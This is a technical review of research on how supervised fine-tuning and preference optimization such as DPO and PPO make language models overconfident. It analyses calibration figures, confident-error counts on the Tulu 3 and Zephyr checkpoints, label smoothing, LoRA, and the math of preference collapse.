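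Suppose that for some kind of request, 70% of good responses open with "Yes" and 30% with "No", and nothing in the request indicates which. On the first pass through the training data, the model can do no better than to give "Yes" a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.61. On later passes it may start to memorize how the response to each prompt begins, which can bring its loss on those prompts close to zero. Memorization doesn't help on new requests. If the model becomes more confident on those too and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95, it is overconfident by 0.25, and its average loss on them is 0.93 instead of 0.61.

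This matches Zhu and colleagues' finding that calibration worsened with each epoch of SFT, while longer pretraining had mostly improved it. They attribute this to fitting a small dataset, and expect a larger, more varied one to do less harm. But they didn't test whether the models had memorized their responses, and one comparison of epochs can't separate memorization from other effects of longer training.

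Sharpening also has to spread from the tuning data to exam questions, whose answer letters may never appear in that data. This could happen if SFT increases the overall scale of the logits. For example, if a model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, making all its logits 1.5 times as large changes these to about 0.75, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.05. The top answer is the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but confidence rises by 0.15 and entropy falls from 1.57 to 1.15 bits. Llama's average entropy fell by about as much after Alpaca tuning (1.59 to 1.14), although an average over thousands of questions is weak evidence about any one of them. Neither Zhu's group nor Huang's measured the scale of the logits before and after tuning, so this explanation remains a guess.

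A second explanation is that Alpaca's data lacks variety. It was generated from a small set of seed tasks, so many of its pairs have similar form and content. A model trained to imitate such predictable text learns to give narrow distributions, and it may keep doing so on tasks where the right answer is less obvious. Zhu and colleagues presume that this is why Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant, though they say the idea rests mostly on intuition. To support it, they converted the responses in both datasets to vectors that represent their meaning and plotted these in two dimensions. OpenAssistant's responses were spread fairly evenly, while Alpaca's formed dense clusters. The plot shows that the datasets differ in variety, but it doesn't establish that this is why Alpaca did more harm, since they also differ in who wrote them, in subject and in style.

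Later results cast doubt on the idea that synthetic data as such is to blame. OpenHermes is also synthetic, yet it harmed the calibration of Mistral and Llama the least, with ECEs of 0.053 and 0.071 averaged over 42 languages, against 0.192 and 0.162 for Alpaca. Gemma, the smallest of the three models, was worst calibrated with OpenHermes. The results fit better with the idea that a more varied or larger dataset protects calibration, at least for the other two models, but nobody varied either property while holding the other fixed.

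Huang, Lu and Zeng offer a third explanation, based on the features that the model computes, meaning the vector of numbers that its last layer passes on to the output layer. They borrow a theorem that Oh and colleagues derived in 2024 for models that combine images and text. Leaving out smaller terms, it has the form

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{error on tuning data} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta,$$

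where *d* is the number of features, σ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix, and Δ is the lowest error that any single model could reach on both kinds of data together. The error here is the squared distance from a calibrated prediction. The more the features duplicate each other, the smaller σ<sub>min</sub> becomes. With two standardized features that have a correlation of ρ, it equals 1 − ρ, so the middle term is 2 when they are unrelated and 20 when the correlation is 0.9. Other studies have found that fine-tuning can make features less diverse, and Huang, Lu and Zeng conclude that this explains why SFT harms calibration.

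The argument is suggestive at best. The inequality gives only an upper bound on the error, and a rise in that bound from 2 to 20 doesn't mean the error has grown, particularly when the error is a squared difference between probabilities and so can't exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that each feature has the same distribution in the tuning data and the test data, which is doubtful when the first consists of chat instructions and the second of exam questions in Yoruba. The researchers didn't measure the diversity of features in their own models, which would have tested the argument directly.

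### LoRA and label smoothing

Two changes to the SFT stage reduced the damage and give some evidence about its cause. The first is LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to some of them. For a weight matrix *W*, the tuned model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. Zhu and colleagues used a rank of 8 and applied LoRA to only two of the matrices in each layer. For LLaMA-7B, this leaves about 4 million trainable parameters, compared with nearly 7 billion in full fine-tuning.

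Models tuned with LoRA were better calibrated than fully fine-tuned ones on all three tests. Further epochs worsened the LoRA models' ECE, often by about 0.001, while the fully fine-tuned model deteriorated visibly. After one epoch on Alpaca, the LoRA model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA. Zhu and colleagues think LoRA helps by reducing forgetting, because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

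Having so few trainable parameters makes a LoRA model less able to memorize 11,000 responses, but it may also mean that the model learned less from them. The three tests don't measure how well the models follow instructions, so they can't show whether LoRA teaches instruction following as well as full fine-tuning does with less damage to calibration, or whether it teaches it less well too. The learning rates also differed (0.0003 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning), though that is normal practice for the two methods.

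Label smoothing, the second change, acts on the one-hot targets. With a smoothing rate β and a vocabulary of *K* tokens, the target for token *k* becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[k = \text{recorded token}] + \frac{\beta}{K}.$$

At β = 0.1, the recorded token has a target of just over 0.9 and the other tokens share the rest equally. The loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded token a probability of about 0.9, so pushing it closer to 1 no longer lowers the loss. For Gemma, with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, this happens when the recorded token's logit is about 14.7 above the others, whereas with one-hot targets the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

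Huang, Lu and Zeng show why smoothing limits confidence. Let *S* be the average of −log *p* over all *K* tokens in the vocabulary, which is the quantity that smoothing adds to the loss. The average gap between the highest logit and the others lies between *S* − log *K* and *S*, so penalizing *S* is roughly the same as penalizing large gaps between logits.

In their experiments, smoothing at a rate of 0.1 lowered ECE in every combination of model, dataset and benchmark, usually with almost no change in accuracy. For models tuned on Tulu3Mixture, it lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma. The multilingual averages above show the same effect, and the smoothing used no data in the test languages.

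How much smoothing recovers depends heavily on the dataset. With OpenHermes and Tulu3Mixture, smoothing brought average ECE over 42 languages back to about the level of the base models, and below it for Gemma. With Alpaca, ECE stayed far above the base level, with 62% to 78% of the increase remaining, depending on the model. This suggests that fitting one-hot targets causes most of the damage from the other two datasets, while something about Alpaca's content causes most of the damage from Alpaca. That would agree with Zhu and colleagues' hunch about homogeneous data, though it doesn't prove it.

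Smoothing can also reduce accuracy and worsen calibration in ways the averages don't show. At a rate of 0.2, Mistral tuned on Alpaca got 46.9% of the English questions right, compared with 54.4% without smoothing. On the Amharic questions, the same model's ECE rose from 0.144 without smoothing to 0.204 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.321 at 0.2. Huang, Lu and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent across languages, and it mostly is, but Alpaca is again the exception. Smoothing also lowers the target for tokens that are certain, such as the second half of a common name, and it doesn't teach the model which of its answers are doubtful.

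Smoothing also doesn't help every model. When the earlier study tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data, smoothing improved the largest and did much less for the two smaller ones. The researchers' explanation is that small models with large vocabularies can't become very overconfident. A model computes its logits by multiplying a vector of *D* numbers by an output matrix, and if the entries of both are bounded, the logits can't exceed a limit proportional to √*D*. When the vocabulary is very large, this limit keeps the entropy above some minimum, which falls as *D* grows and rises with vocabulary size.

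Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this account well. It has a small *D* (2,304) and a very large vocabulary, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models. The paper argues that Gemma's soft cap on logits, a function that squeezes large values, lets a small model become overconfident. But squeezing makes the logits smaller, and by the paper's own theorem smaller logits should raise the minimum entropy. The theorem also concerns entropy over the whole vocabulary, whereas the calibration tests use only the relative probabilities of the answer options. Why Gemma reacts so strongly to ordinary SFT is still unexplained.

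### PPO after SFT

Zhu and colleagues also applied PPO to a model that had already been through SFT, LLaMA-7B trained on Alpaca for three epochs. They trained a LLaMA reward model for two epochs on open comparison data, in which GPT-4 had ranked its own responses to Alpaca's instructions alongside those of GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. They then ran PPO against this reward model for three epochs.

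ECE did not rise significantly above the SFT model's on any of the three tests, and it did not rise with further epochs of PPO. The increase over the base model had come from SFT. Zhu and colleagues write in their summary of findings that RLHF helps to maintain calibration, but in the body of the paper they conclude more cautiously that it "might not do further harm" to an instruction-tuned model.

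The experiment supports little more than the careful version of the claim. The researchers used LoRA for the PPO stage to save compute, and their own SFT runs had shown that LoRA protects calibration. PPO with full fine-tuning might have harmed calibration more. The learning rate was also about twenty times lower than in their LoRA runs for SFT, and they limited responses to 128 tokens. They do not report how much the reward rose or how far the model's responses changed, so PPO may have had little effect on calibration because it had little effect on the model.

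The prompts and the starting model may matter too. PPO used the same Alpaca instructions as SFT, so it didn't expose the model to new material. If PPO started from the fully fine-tuned model, it started from the worst calibrated of the supervised models, which left less room for confidence to rise. The experiment also used only one base model, one source of rankings and one reward model. It is good evidence that SFT can cause most of the damage in a full pipeline of SFT and PPO. It is much weaker evidence that PPO is harmless, and not all later studies of preference optimization agree that it is. Starting PPO from the better calibrated OpenAssistant model would have been a harder test.

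## How much does direct preference optimization add after supervised tuning?

Zhu and colleagues tried PPO on one model, where it changed calibration little, but their PPO stage was light. The released ladders, which use DPO, allow a test of preference optimization at the strength developers actually use.

Huang and colleagues, in *The Alignment Paradox*, also tested every checkpoint of the Zephyr and Tulu 3 (8B) ladders on their 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which is built from Wikidata facts, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote. The models answered by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and an answer counted as right if it matched a known name of the correct entity. Confidence is again the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. To check the scoring, two annotators reread 500 confident errors (answers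 scored as wrong with a confidence of at least 0.95) from the paper's Instruct models and confirmed that 493 were false.

| Ladder and stage | Tokens per answer (right / wrong) | Right with confidence ≥ 0.95 | Confident errors | First-token entropy | First-token logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3: base | 2.5 / 2.6 | 6.49% | 63 (0.28%) | 3.625 | 1.256 |
| Tulu 3: SFT | 3.1 / 3.3 | 13.25% | 258 (1.16%) | 2.818 | 1.465 |
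| Tulu 3: DPO | 3.2 / 3.5 | 21.29% | 621 (2.79%) | 2.150 | 1.776 |
| Tulu 3: RLVR | 3.0 / 3.2 | 24.62% | 852 (3.83%) | 1.936 | 2.024 |
| Zephyr: base | 3.0 / 3.2 | 12.96% | 186 (0.84%) | 3.148 | 1.586 |
| Zephyr: SFT | 9.6 / 12.5 | 0.36% | 13 (0.06%) | 1.981 | 1.466 |
| Zephyr: DPO | 29.3 / 40.9 | 14.97% | 655 (2.99%) | 0.698 | 3.847 |

### The Tulu 3 ladder

Every stage of Tulu 3 added confident errors. SFT roughly quadrupled them, DPO multiplied them by 2.4, and RLVR by another 1.4.

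The count of confident errors doesn't by itself show miscalibration. A model that had learned more facts would give more confident answers, and a few of those would still be wrong. Tulu 3's confident right answers did rise from 6.49% to 24.62% of the questions. But in a calibrated model, no more than 5% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 should be wrong. The share of confident answers that were wrong was within that limit for the base model, at 4.1%, but rose to 8.0% after SFT, 11.6% after DPO and 13.5% after RLVR.

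The answers that each stage added to the confident group were also less reliable than those added by the stage before. SFT enlarged the group by 7.6% of all questions, and about 12% of that net addition was wrong. DPO added 9.7% of questions, of which about 17% were wrong, and RLVR added 4.4%, of which about 24% were wrong. Some decline is expected if a model first becomes confident about the facts it knows best, because later gains in confidence must then come from harder questions.

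### Dividing the change between the stages

The three stages' shares of the total change from the base model to the RLVR model depend on which quantity is measured. The shares below are calculated from the Tulu 3 figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Quantity | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in first-token entropy | 48% | 40% | 13% |
| Growth in first-token logit margin | 27% | 40% | 32% |
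| Added confident errors | 25% | 46% | 29% |
| Confident errors, by growth factor | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Rise in the share of confident answers that are wrong | 42% | 38% | 20% |
| Confident errors beyond 5% of confident answers | 18% | 48% | 34% |

DPO accounts for a fairly stable share of the change through RLVR, between a third and a half. SFT's share ranges from 18% to 54%, so which of the two stages appears to contribute more depends on the measure. If we leave out RLVR and divide only the change up to the DPO checkpoint, DPO's share ranges from 38% (by growth factor) to 72% (by errors beyond 5%).

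Counts of confident errors make SFT look less harmful than DPO, partly because they depend on a threshold. Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. If SFT triples the odds, confidence rises to 0.875, and if DPO triples them again, it rises to 0.955. Both stages raise the odds by the same factor, but if the threshold lies between 0.875 and 0.955, the count attributes the confident error entirely to DPO. Growth factors have the opposite bias, making SFT look worse because the number of confident errors is very small before it.

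A different problem with entropy is that it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. It also covers the model's whole vocabulary, so it can fall a lot without any change in the relative odds of the leading candidates. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.3 for one name, 0.1 for another and 0.01 for each of 60 other tokens. Its entropy is 3.35. If training removes 40 of the 60 and doubles the probabilities of the two names, entropy drops to 1.55, but the first name is still three times as likely as the second and the logit margin stays at 1.10. On a multiple-choice test, removing other tokens like this would not change confidence.

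Much of the entropy that Tulu 3 lost during SFT may have been uncertainty about how to phrase an answer. A base model is unsure how an answer should begin as well as what the fact is, and SFT teaches it the expected form. Huang and colleagues describe SFT as shrinking entropy and preference optimization as then widening margins. The Tulu 3 figures fit this only loosely, since DPO accounts for 40% of the fall in entropy and SFT for 27% of the growth in the margin.

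The last two rows of the table matter most for calibration because they compare confidence with correctness. In those rows, DPO's share is 38% and 48%, and SFT's is 42% and 18%. The threshold still favors SFT, especially in the last row, so the 18% is not a reliable estimate of SFT's true share. The results suggest that DPO did about as much damage as SFT at the top of the confidence range, and possibly more.

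### Why Zephyr's SFT model looks so modest

Differences in answer length explain most of the change in confident errors in the Zephyr rows, which fall from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rise fifty-fold after DPO. The base model gave bare names of about three tokens, while the SFT model wrote whole sentences, so the drop overstates how much SFT reduces overconfidence.

The geometric mean includes the model's uncertainty at every point in a sentence where it could have chosen another word without changing the meaning. In an 11-token answer, two tokens with a probability of 0.75 each lower the mean to 0.949, even if the model is certain of everything else, including the name. So the SFT model could be certain of a wrong name without making a confident error by the paper's definition.

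Huang and colleagues give the same explanation, and support it by lowering the threshold to 0.80. At that threshold the SFT model makes 1,473 confident errors, about 10% more than the base model's 1,341. This comparison is imperfect too, because averaging over a long answer can also mask a doubtful token. If a 12-token answer contains one token with a probability of 0.2, and the model is certain of the rest, the mean is 0.87. In a three-token answer, the mean would be 0.58.

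This second effect matters more for the DPO model, whose wrong answers average 41 tokens. If a 40-token answer has one token at 0.2 and the others average 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.951, so the answer counts as a confident error although the model gave the doubtful token only a 20% chance. Some of the 655 confident errors after DPO may be of this kind. To check whether cutting answers short had distorted the count, the team compared limits of 32 and 64 tokens and found that the rate of confident errors hardly changed (3.10% against 2.99%). But about half the answers reached the lower limit and a third reached the higher, so the model was clearly not just naming the entity, and the check doesn't test for dilution.

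First-token entropy, which doesn't depend on answer length, fell by 1.17 during Zephyr's SFT stage and 1.28 during DPO, or 48% and 52% of the total drop. For Tulu 3, the split is 55% and 45%, leaving out RLVR. The paper treats the first token as the point where the model commits to an answer. That is plausible for Tulu 3, whose answers are about three tokens long. But Zephyr answers in sentences, and the first token of a sentence is more likely to be "The" than part of a name. Zephyr's low entropy after DPO, equivalent to about two equally likely openings, may mainly mean that its sentences start in a more uniform way.

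The margin results are another reason for doubt. According to the paper's caption, entropy and margin both show steady sharpening at every stage, but Zephyr's margin fell slightly during SFT, from 1.586 to 1.466, before DPO raised it to 3.847. The Zephyr results show that DPO changed the model a great deal, but not how much of that change was overconfidence about facts.

### Conflicts in the figures

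The ladder table has no ECE or accuracy for any stage, so Δ<sub>SFT</sub> and Δ<sub>pref</sub> can't be calculated from it. The confident errors beyond the 5% limit give a lower bound on the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Among 22,267 questions, there are about 98 of these errors after SFT, 353 after DPO and 535 after RLVR, so answers at or above 0.95 confidence contribute at least 0.004, 0.016 and 0.024 to the gap. The full gap could be many times larger, since the Tulu 3 models gave most of their answers with less than 0.95 confidence.

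Other results in the paper are also inconsistent, like the accuracies and ECEs for Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 base model, the first step of the Tulu 3 ladder, has 63 confident errors in the ladder table, 38 in the main comparison, and 23 when the separate PopQA and TriviaQA results are added together. All three counts should describe the same model on the same questions with the same threshold, and random variation can't explain the differences because decoding was greedy.

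The additive split barely depends on which figure is right. If the base model made 23 confident errors rather than 63, SFT would account for 28% of the added errors instead of 25%, and DPO for 44% instead of 46%. SFT's growth factor would change much more, from 4.1 to 11.2.

A larger worry is that the description of the ladder doesn't state which prompt each checkpoint received. If the base models got a plain list of questions and answers and the tuned models got a chat template, some of the jump at the SFT stage comes from the template, which the paper's tests show can raise the number of confident errors. The steps from SFT to DPO and from DPO to RLVR are less likely to be affected, because they compare chat models that would normally get the same template.

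### How the length of DPO training matters

The ladders show the effect of DPO as the developers applied it. Huang and colleagues also ran DPO themselves, on a Llama 3.1 SFT model with only 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Confident errors rose from 102 to 132, or by 29%, compared with 141% at the same stage in the Tulu 3 ladder.

One epoch of DPO barely changed a Mistral 7B chat model that was already badly overconfident, raising its confident errors from 1,615 to 1,630. It took many passes over the same few preference pairs to make the model clearly worse. The count reached 2,409 after eight epochs, then fell to 2,137 after ten. (Two tables in the paper disagree about epochs two to five, but not about these counts.) ECE and the average logit margin rose throughout, the margin from 3.61 after the first epoch to 4.51 after the tenth.

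On Qwen3-8B, DPO didn't noticeably widen the margin. The researchers attribute this to the model's high first-token entropy before DPO (1.65), but they don't test that explanation. Their DPO variant that limits the margin also made little difference on this model, as one would expect if there was no growth to limit. The harm from DPO seems to depend on both the starting model and the length of training, so the Tulu 3 result is one point in a wide range.

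### Multiple-choice questions after DPO

Xiao and colleagues report the fullest set of ECE figures for DPO-trained models. They tested each model on 2,000 questions from a mix of MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge (harder school science).

| Model after DPO | Accuracy, mix | ECE, mix | Classwise error, mix | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC | Classwise error, ARC |
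|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.095 | 78.1% | 0.121 | 0.065 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.1% | 0.156 | 0.087 | 66.4% | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 0.201 | 0.091 | 75.7% | 0.132 | 0.110 |

If Tulu 3 is overconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 0.195 means that its average confidence on the mixed questions was about 0.82, while its accuracy was 62%. Full confidence on every question would have given an ECE of 0.377, so a further training stage could still have made its calibration worse.

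When a model is equally overconfident about every letter, its classwise error is about half its ECE, because the excess probability on the chosen option is missing from the other three. All three models show roughly that ratio on the mixed questions. On ARC, however, OLMo 2's classwise error is as large as its ECE, and Mistral's is not much smaller. This is probably because the two models favor particular letters there, so too much probability on one letter offsets too little on another when the letters are pooled. ECE alone would miss this fault, which would be different from general overconfidence.

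None of this shows how much DPO added. The paper charts Tulu's ECE at the pretrained, SFT and DPO stages but gives numbers only for the DPO stage. The multilingual study by Huang, Lu and colleagues allows a rough estimate. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.020 on English MMLU questions before tuning and 0.092 after SFT on Tulu3Mixture. Combined with Tulu's 0.195, these figures give a Δ<sub>SFT</sub> of about 0.07 and a Δ<sub>pref</sub> of about 0.10, a split similar to those in the ladder. This estimate deserves little weight because the two studies used different questions and prompts, and the SFT model in the multilingual study was not the one the Allen Institute went on to train with DPO.

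The Tulu figure may also reflect RLVR, and the Tulu results in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) may too, because that paper uses the same download link. The OLMo 2 figure doesn't reflect RLVR, because its link leads to the institute's DPO checkpoint.

Accuracy changes between the stages too, and some of the added confidence is deserved. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives the accuracy of the Tulu models on Llama 3.1 8B at three stages:

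| Benchmark | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.5% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.3% | 33.8% | 39.7% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 32.4% | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 15.7% | 30.6% | 45.1% |

Average confidence could have risen during DPO by 0.034 on MMLU and 0.163 on GSM8K without making the model more overconfident. The base model scored 41.5% on MMLU, far below the 60.3% that Huang, Lu and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, so much of the apparent gain from SFT probably reflects the test setup rather than new knowledge. This objection applies less to the gain from DPO, because the SFT model could already answer in the required form.

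### Other data, other splits

Training with different objectives on the same data can separate the effect of the DPO objective from that of the data used at each stage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applies SFT, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using identical training data from seven benchmark tasks. The SFT model had an average ECE of 0.034, and the paper reports that DPO and GRPO degraded calibration.

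This supports the view that the preference loss itself does harm, as Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests. But the training data covered the same tasks as the tests, and log loss should give calibrated probabilities there anyway. The starting model had also already been through reinforcement learning, and the researchers think SFT repaired calibration that this earlier stage had damaged. Results from Zhu's group and from Huang, Lu and colleagues suggest the opposite on exam questions after SFT on general chat data. The findings are compatible if SFT calibrates a model on what it trains on and sharpens its predictions elsewhere.

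The opposite test keeps the order of the objectives and changes the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3, a later Allen Institute model, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It measures how varied the models' answers to the same prompt are, which is closely related to the entropy in the ladder table but is not a measure of calibration. Diversity fell most sharply during SFT in the version whose SFT data came from two teacher models, and during DPO in a version with data from many sources.

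If calibration behaves in the same way, DPO's share of the damage depends on how broad the SFT data is. SFT on narrow data would cause most of the possible sharpening and leave little for DPO to add, while SFT on broad data would leave more. This fits Alpaca's effect on calibration in the SFT experiments, and it may be why DPO accounts for so much of the damage in Tulu 3, which has a mix of 940,000 SFT examples.

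The Olmo 3 study also found that on some tasks nearly all of the lost diversity came from dropping wrong answers, which is an improvement, while on others most of it was lost among correct answers. In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model recovered a modest part of the diversity lost during DPO, whereas Tulu 3's entropy kept falling during RLVR.

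## Why would preference training make a model overconfident?

DPO made the Tulu 3 and Zephyr models more confident on trivia questions that their preference pairs did not target. This may be partly due to the objective that DPO shares with PPO-based RLHF. At the usual settings, a model that optimized this objective perfectly would greatly exaggerate the preferences in its training data.

### The objective and its optimum

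In RLHF, developers look for the model π that, for each prompt *x*, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for response *y*, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, so β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the SFT model.

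The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π\* into the objective, which then equals β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore the SFT model with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled.

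The rewards come from comparisons between answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired choices, a judge prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ with probability σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the answers' rewards and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). If 60% of people prefer answer 1, a reward model that fits their choices scores it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher than answer 2.

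DPO skips the reward model by running the formula for π\* backwards. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that is the same for every response and so cancels from any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for a preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected response *y<sub>l</sub>*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

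The margin Δ measures how far training has raised the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. If a fraction *p* of judges prefer the first response, the average loss is −*p* log σ(βΔ) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−βΔ). This is ordinary log loss, so it is lowest when σ(βΔ) = *p*, which means

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At its optimum, RLHF changes the log odds by the same amount, the reward gap divided by β. The two methods therefore have the same optimum if some set of rewards can fit the preferences. No set of rewards can fit circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A).

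DPO's log loss favors calibration of σ(βΔ), the predicted probability that a judge would choose one response over the other. This equals the model's own probability of writing that response rather than the other only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability.

### Preference collapse

Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to give answer 1 or answer 2, and 60% of people prefer answer 1. With β = 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of answer 1 by 1.5, so the model gives that answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, so the model gives answer 1 about 98% of the time.

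| β | Probability of answer 1 if 60% prefer it | Probability of answer 1 if 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result for any number of responses. It puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO, and gives 0.01 as the value in Zephyr's recipe. At β = 0.01, the optimum raises the odds implied by people's preferences to the hundredth power.

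Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for a trained model that favors one response by more than the human preference for it:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

A low β is the main cause of collapse, but not the only one. If the SFT model already gave answer 1 with a probability of 80%, the optimal model at β = 1 would give it with a probability of 86%, although only 60% of people prefer that answer.

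Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the KL term, because its single weight, β, controls both how close the model stays to the reference and how varied its responses are. A developer who lowers β to let the model improve on the SFT model therefore also reduces variety. Removing the term entirely would make the collapse worse, since the optimum would then put all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

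Collapse toward the majority is not always overconfidence, because an answer that 60% of judges prefer may be right far more than 60% of the time. If individual judges are careless but the majority is nearly always right, a model that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time may be well calibrated. The same model is overconfident by 38 points if the majority is right only 60% of the time.

This matters because preference data are noisy. According to Slocum and colleagues, raters disagree 37% of the time on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset. If every pair were equally contested, about three quarters of raters would prefer the more popular response. If the model initially found both responses equally likely, training with β = 0.1 would turn those odds of 3 to 1 into about 59,000 to 1. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement is probably random error, in which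 case exaggerating the majority view removes some of the noise, as a majority vote would. But training would also exaggerate preferences that come from a shared mistaken belief or from an answer's style alone.

### Does DPO push margins to infinity?

Huang and colleagues offer a stronger theory, in which preference training has no stopping point at all. Their theorem concerns a pair of responses about a fact that the reference model doesn't know, so that it gives both responses about the same tiny probability. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

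$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which is negative for every finite Δ. Gradient descent therefore always gains by widening the margin. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two highest logits at the first token goes to infinity and that first-token entropy goes to zero. If the model's knowledge stays the same meanwhile, its calibration must get worse.

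The derivative is correct, but it assumes that every judgment of the pair goes the same way. If a fraction *p* of judges prefer the first response and the rest prefer the second, the derivative of the average loss is

$$-\beta\,\bigl(p - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr),$$

which is zero at the finite optimum above. With *p* = 0.6 and β = 0.1, training stops widening the margin at Δ = 4.05, and any further widening raises the loss.

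Which case applies depends on how much the model memorizes. Preference datasets usually contain one judgment per pair, so if a model learns each pair separately, every preference is unanimous and Δ has no limit. If it learns only general patterns, it sees similar pairs with conflicting labels, which limit its margins as a split vote would. Zephyr fitted its training pairs perfectly after one of its three epochs of DPO, so the theorem's assumption is realistic for the later epochs of a long run.

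Even with unanimous labels, the margin stays far from infinite, because the push weakens as the margin grows. The factor σ(−βΔ) is 0.5 at the start, 0.05 when βΔ reaches 3, and 0.007 when it reaches 5. If gradient descent could adjust the margin directly, with a constant step size, βΔ would eventually grow like the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long would add about 2.3 to βΔ.

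Huang and colleagues also argue that SFT is milder than DPO because its push on a token's logit, 1 − π, shrinks as the token's probability π rises. DPO's push on a token in the preferred response is 1 − π multiplied by βσ(−βΔ), which they describe as an external accelerator. But σ is always below 1, so at β = 0.1 this factor is below 0.1 and makes the push smaller. The formula therefore does not support the idea of an accelerator, though the raw sizes are weak evidence of which stage sharpens a model more, because common training algorithms rescale gradients.

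The weakest step in the proof goes from the margin between two responses to the logits of a single token. Huang and colleagues assert this step without deriving it, and it can fail. Suppose a model gives each of five cities a probability of 0.2 as someone's birthplace, and each city's name is one token. The preferred response names Lima and the rejected one names Quito. DPO can reduce its loss by lowering Quito's probability to one in a billion and dividing the rest equally among the other four cities. The margin Δ is then about 19, but Lima and the three remaining cities each have a probability of 0.25, so the gap between the top two logits is zero.

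Response length weakens the connection further, since a margin of 4.05 could come from one token or from hundreds. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected response's probability doesn't change, raising the probability of each preferred token by about 2% is enough to produce that margin. A model could therefore collapse on whole responses while its confidence at each token hardly changed.

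The theorem also doesn't explain why wrong answers should gain more confidence than right ones, because its derivative is negative for any pair with a unanimous label, whether or not the model knows the fact. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, DPO widened the first-token margin of Mistral 7B but not that of Qwen3-8B. The theorem identifies a pressure in the DPO loss, but how much that pressure affects a given model has to be measured by experiment.

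### From whole responses to answer letters

On a multiple-choice exam, the model chooses between the letters A to D, and it has probably never seen a preference between them. Xiao and colleagues claim that collapse still leads to overconfidence there, in two steps. First, a model trained to favor *y<sub>w</sub>* heavily over *y<sub>l</sub>* also comes to favor one response heavily in pairs it has not seen. Then, on a multiple-choice question, it favors one letter heavily, whether or not that letter is correct.

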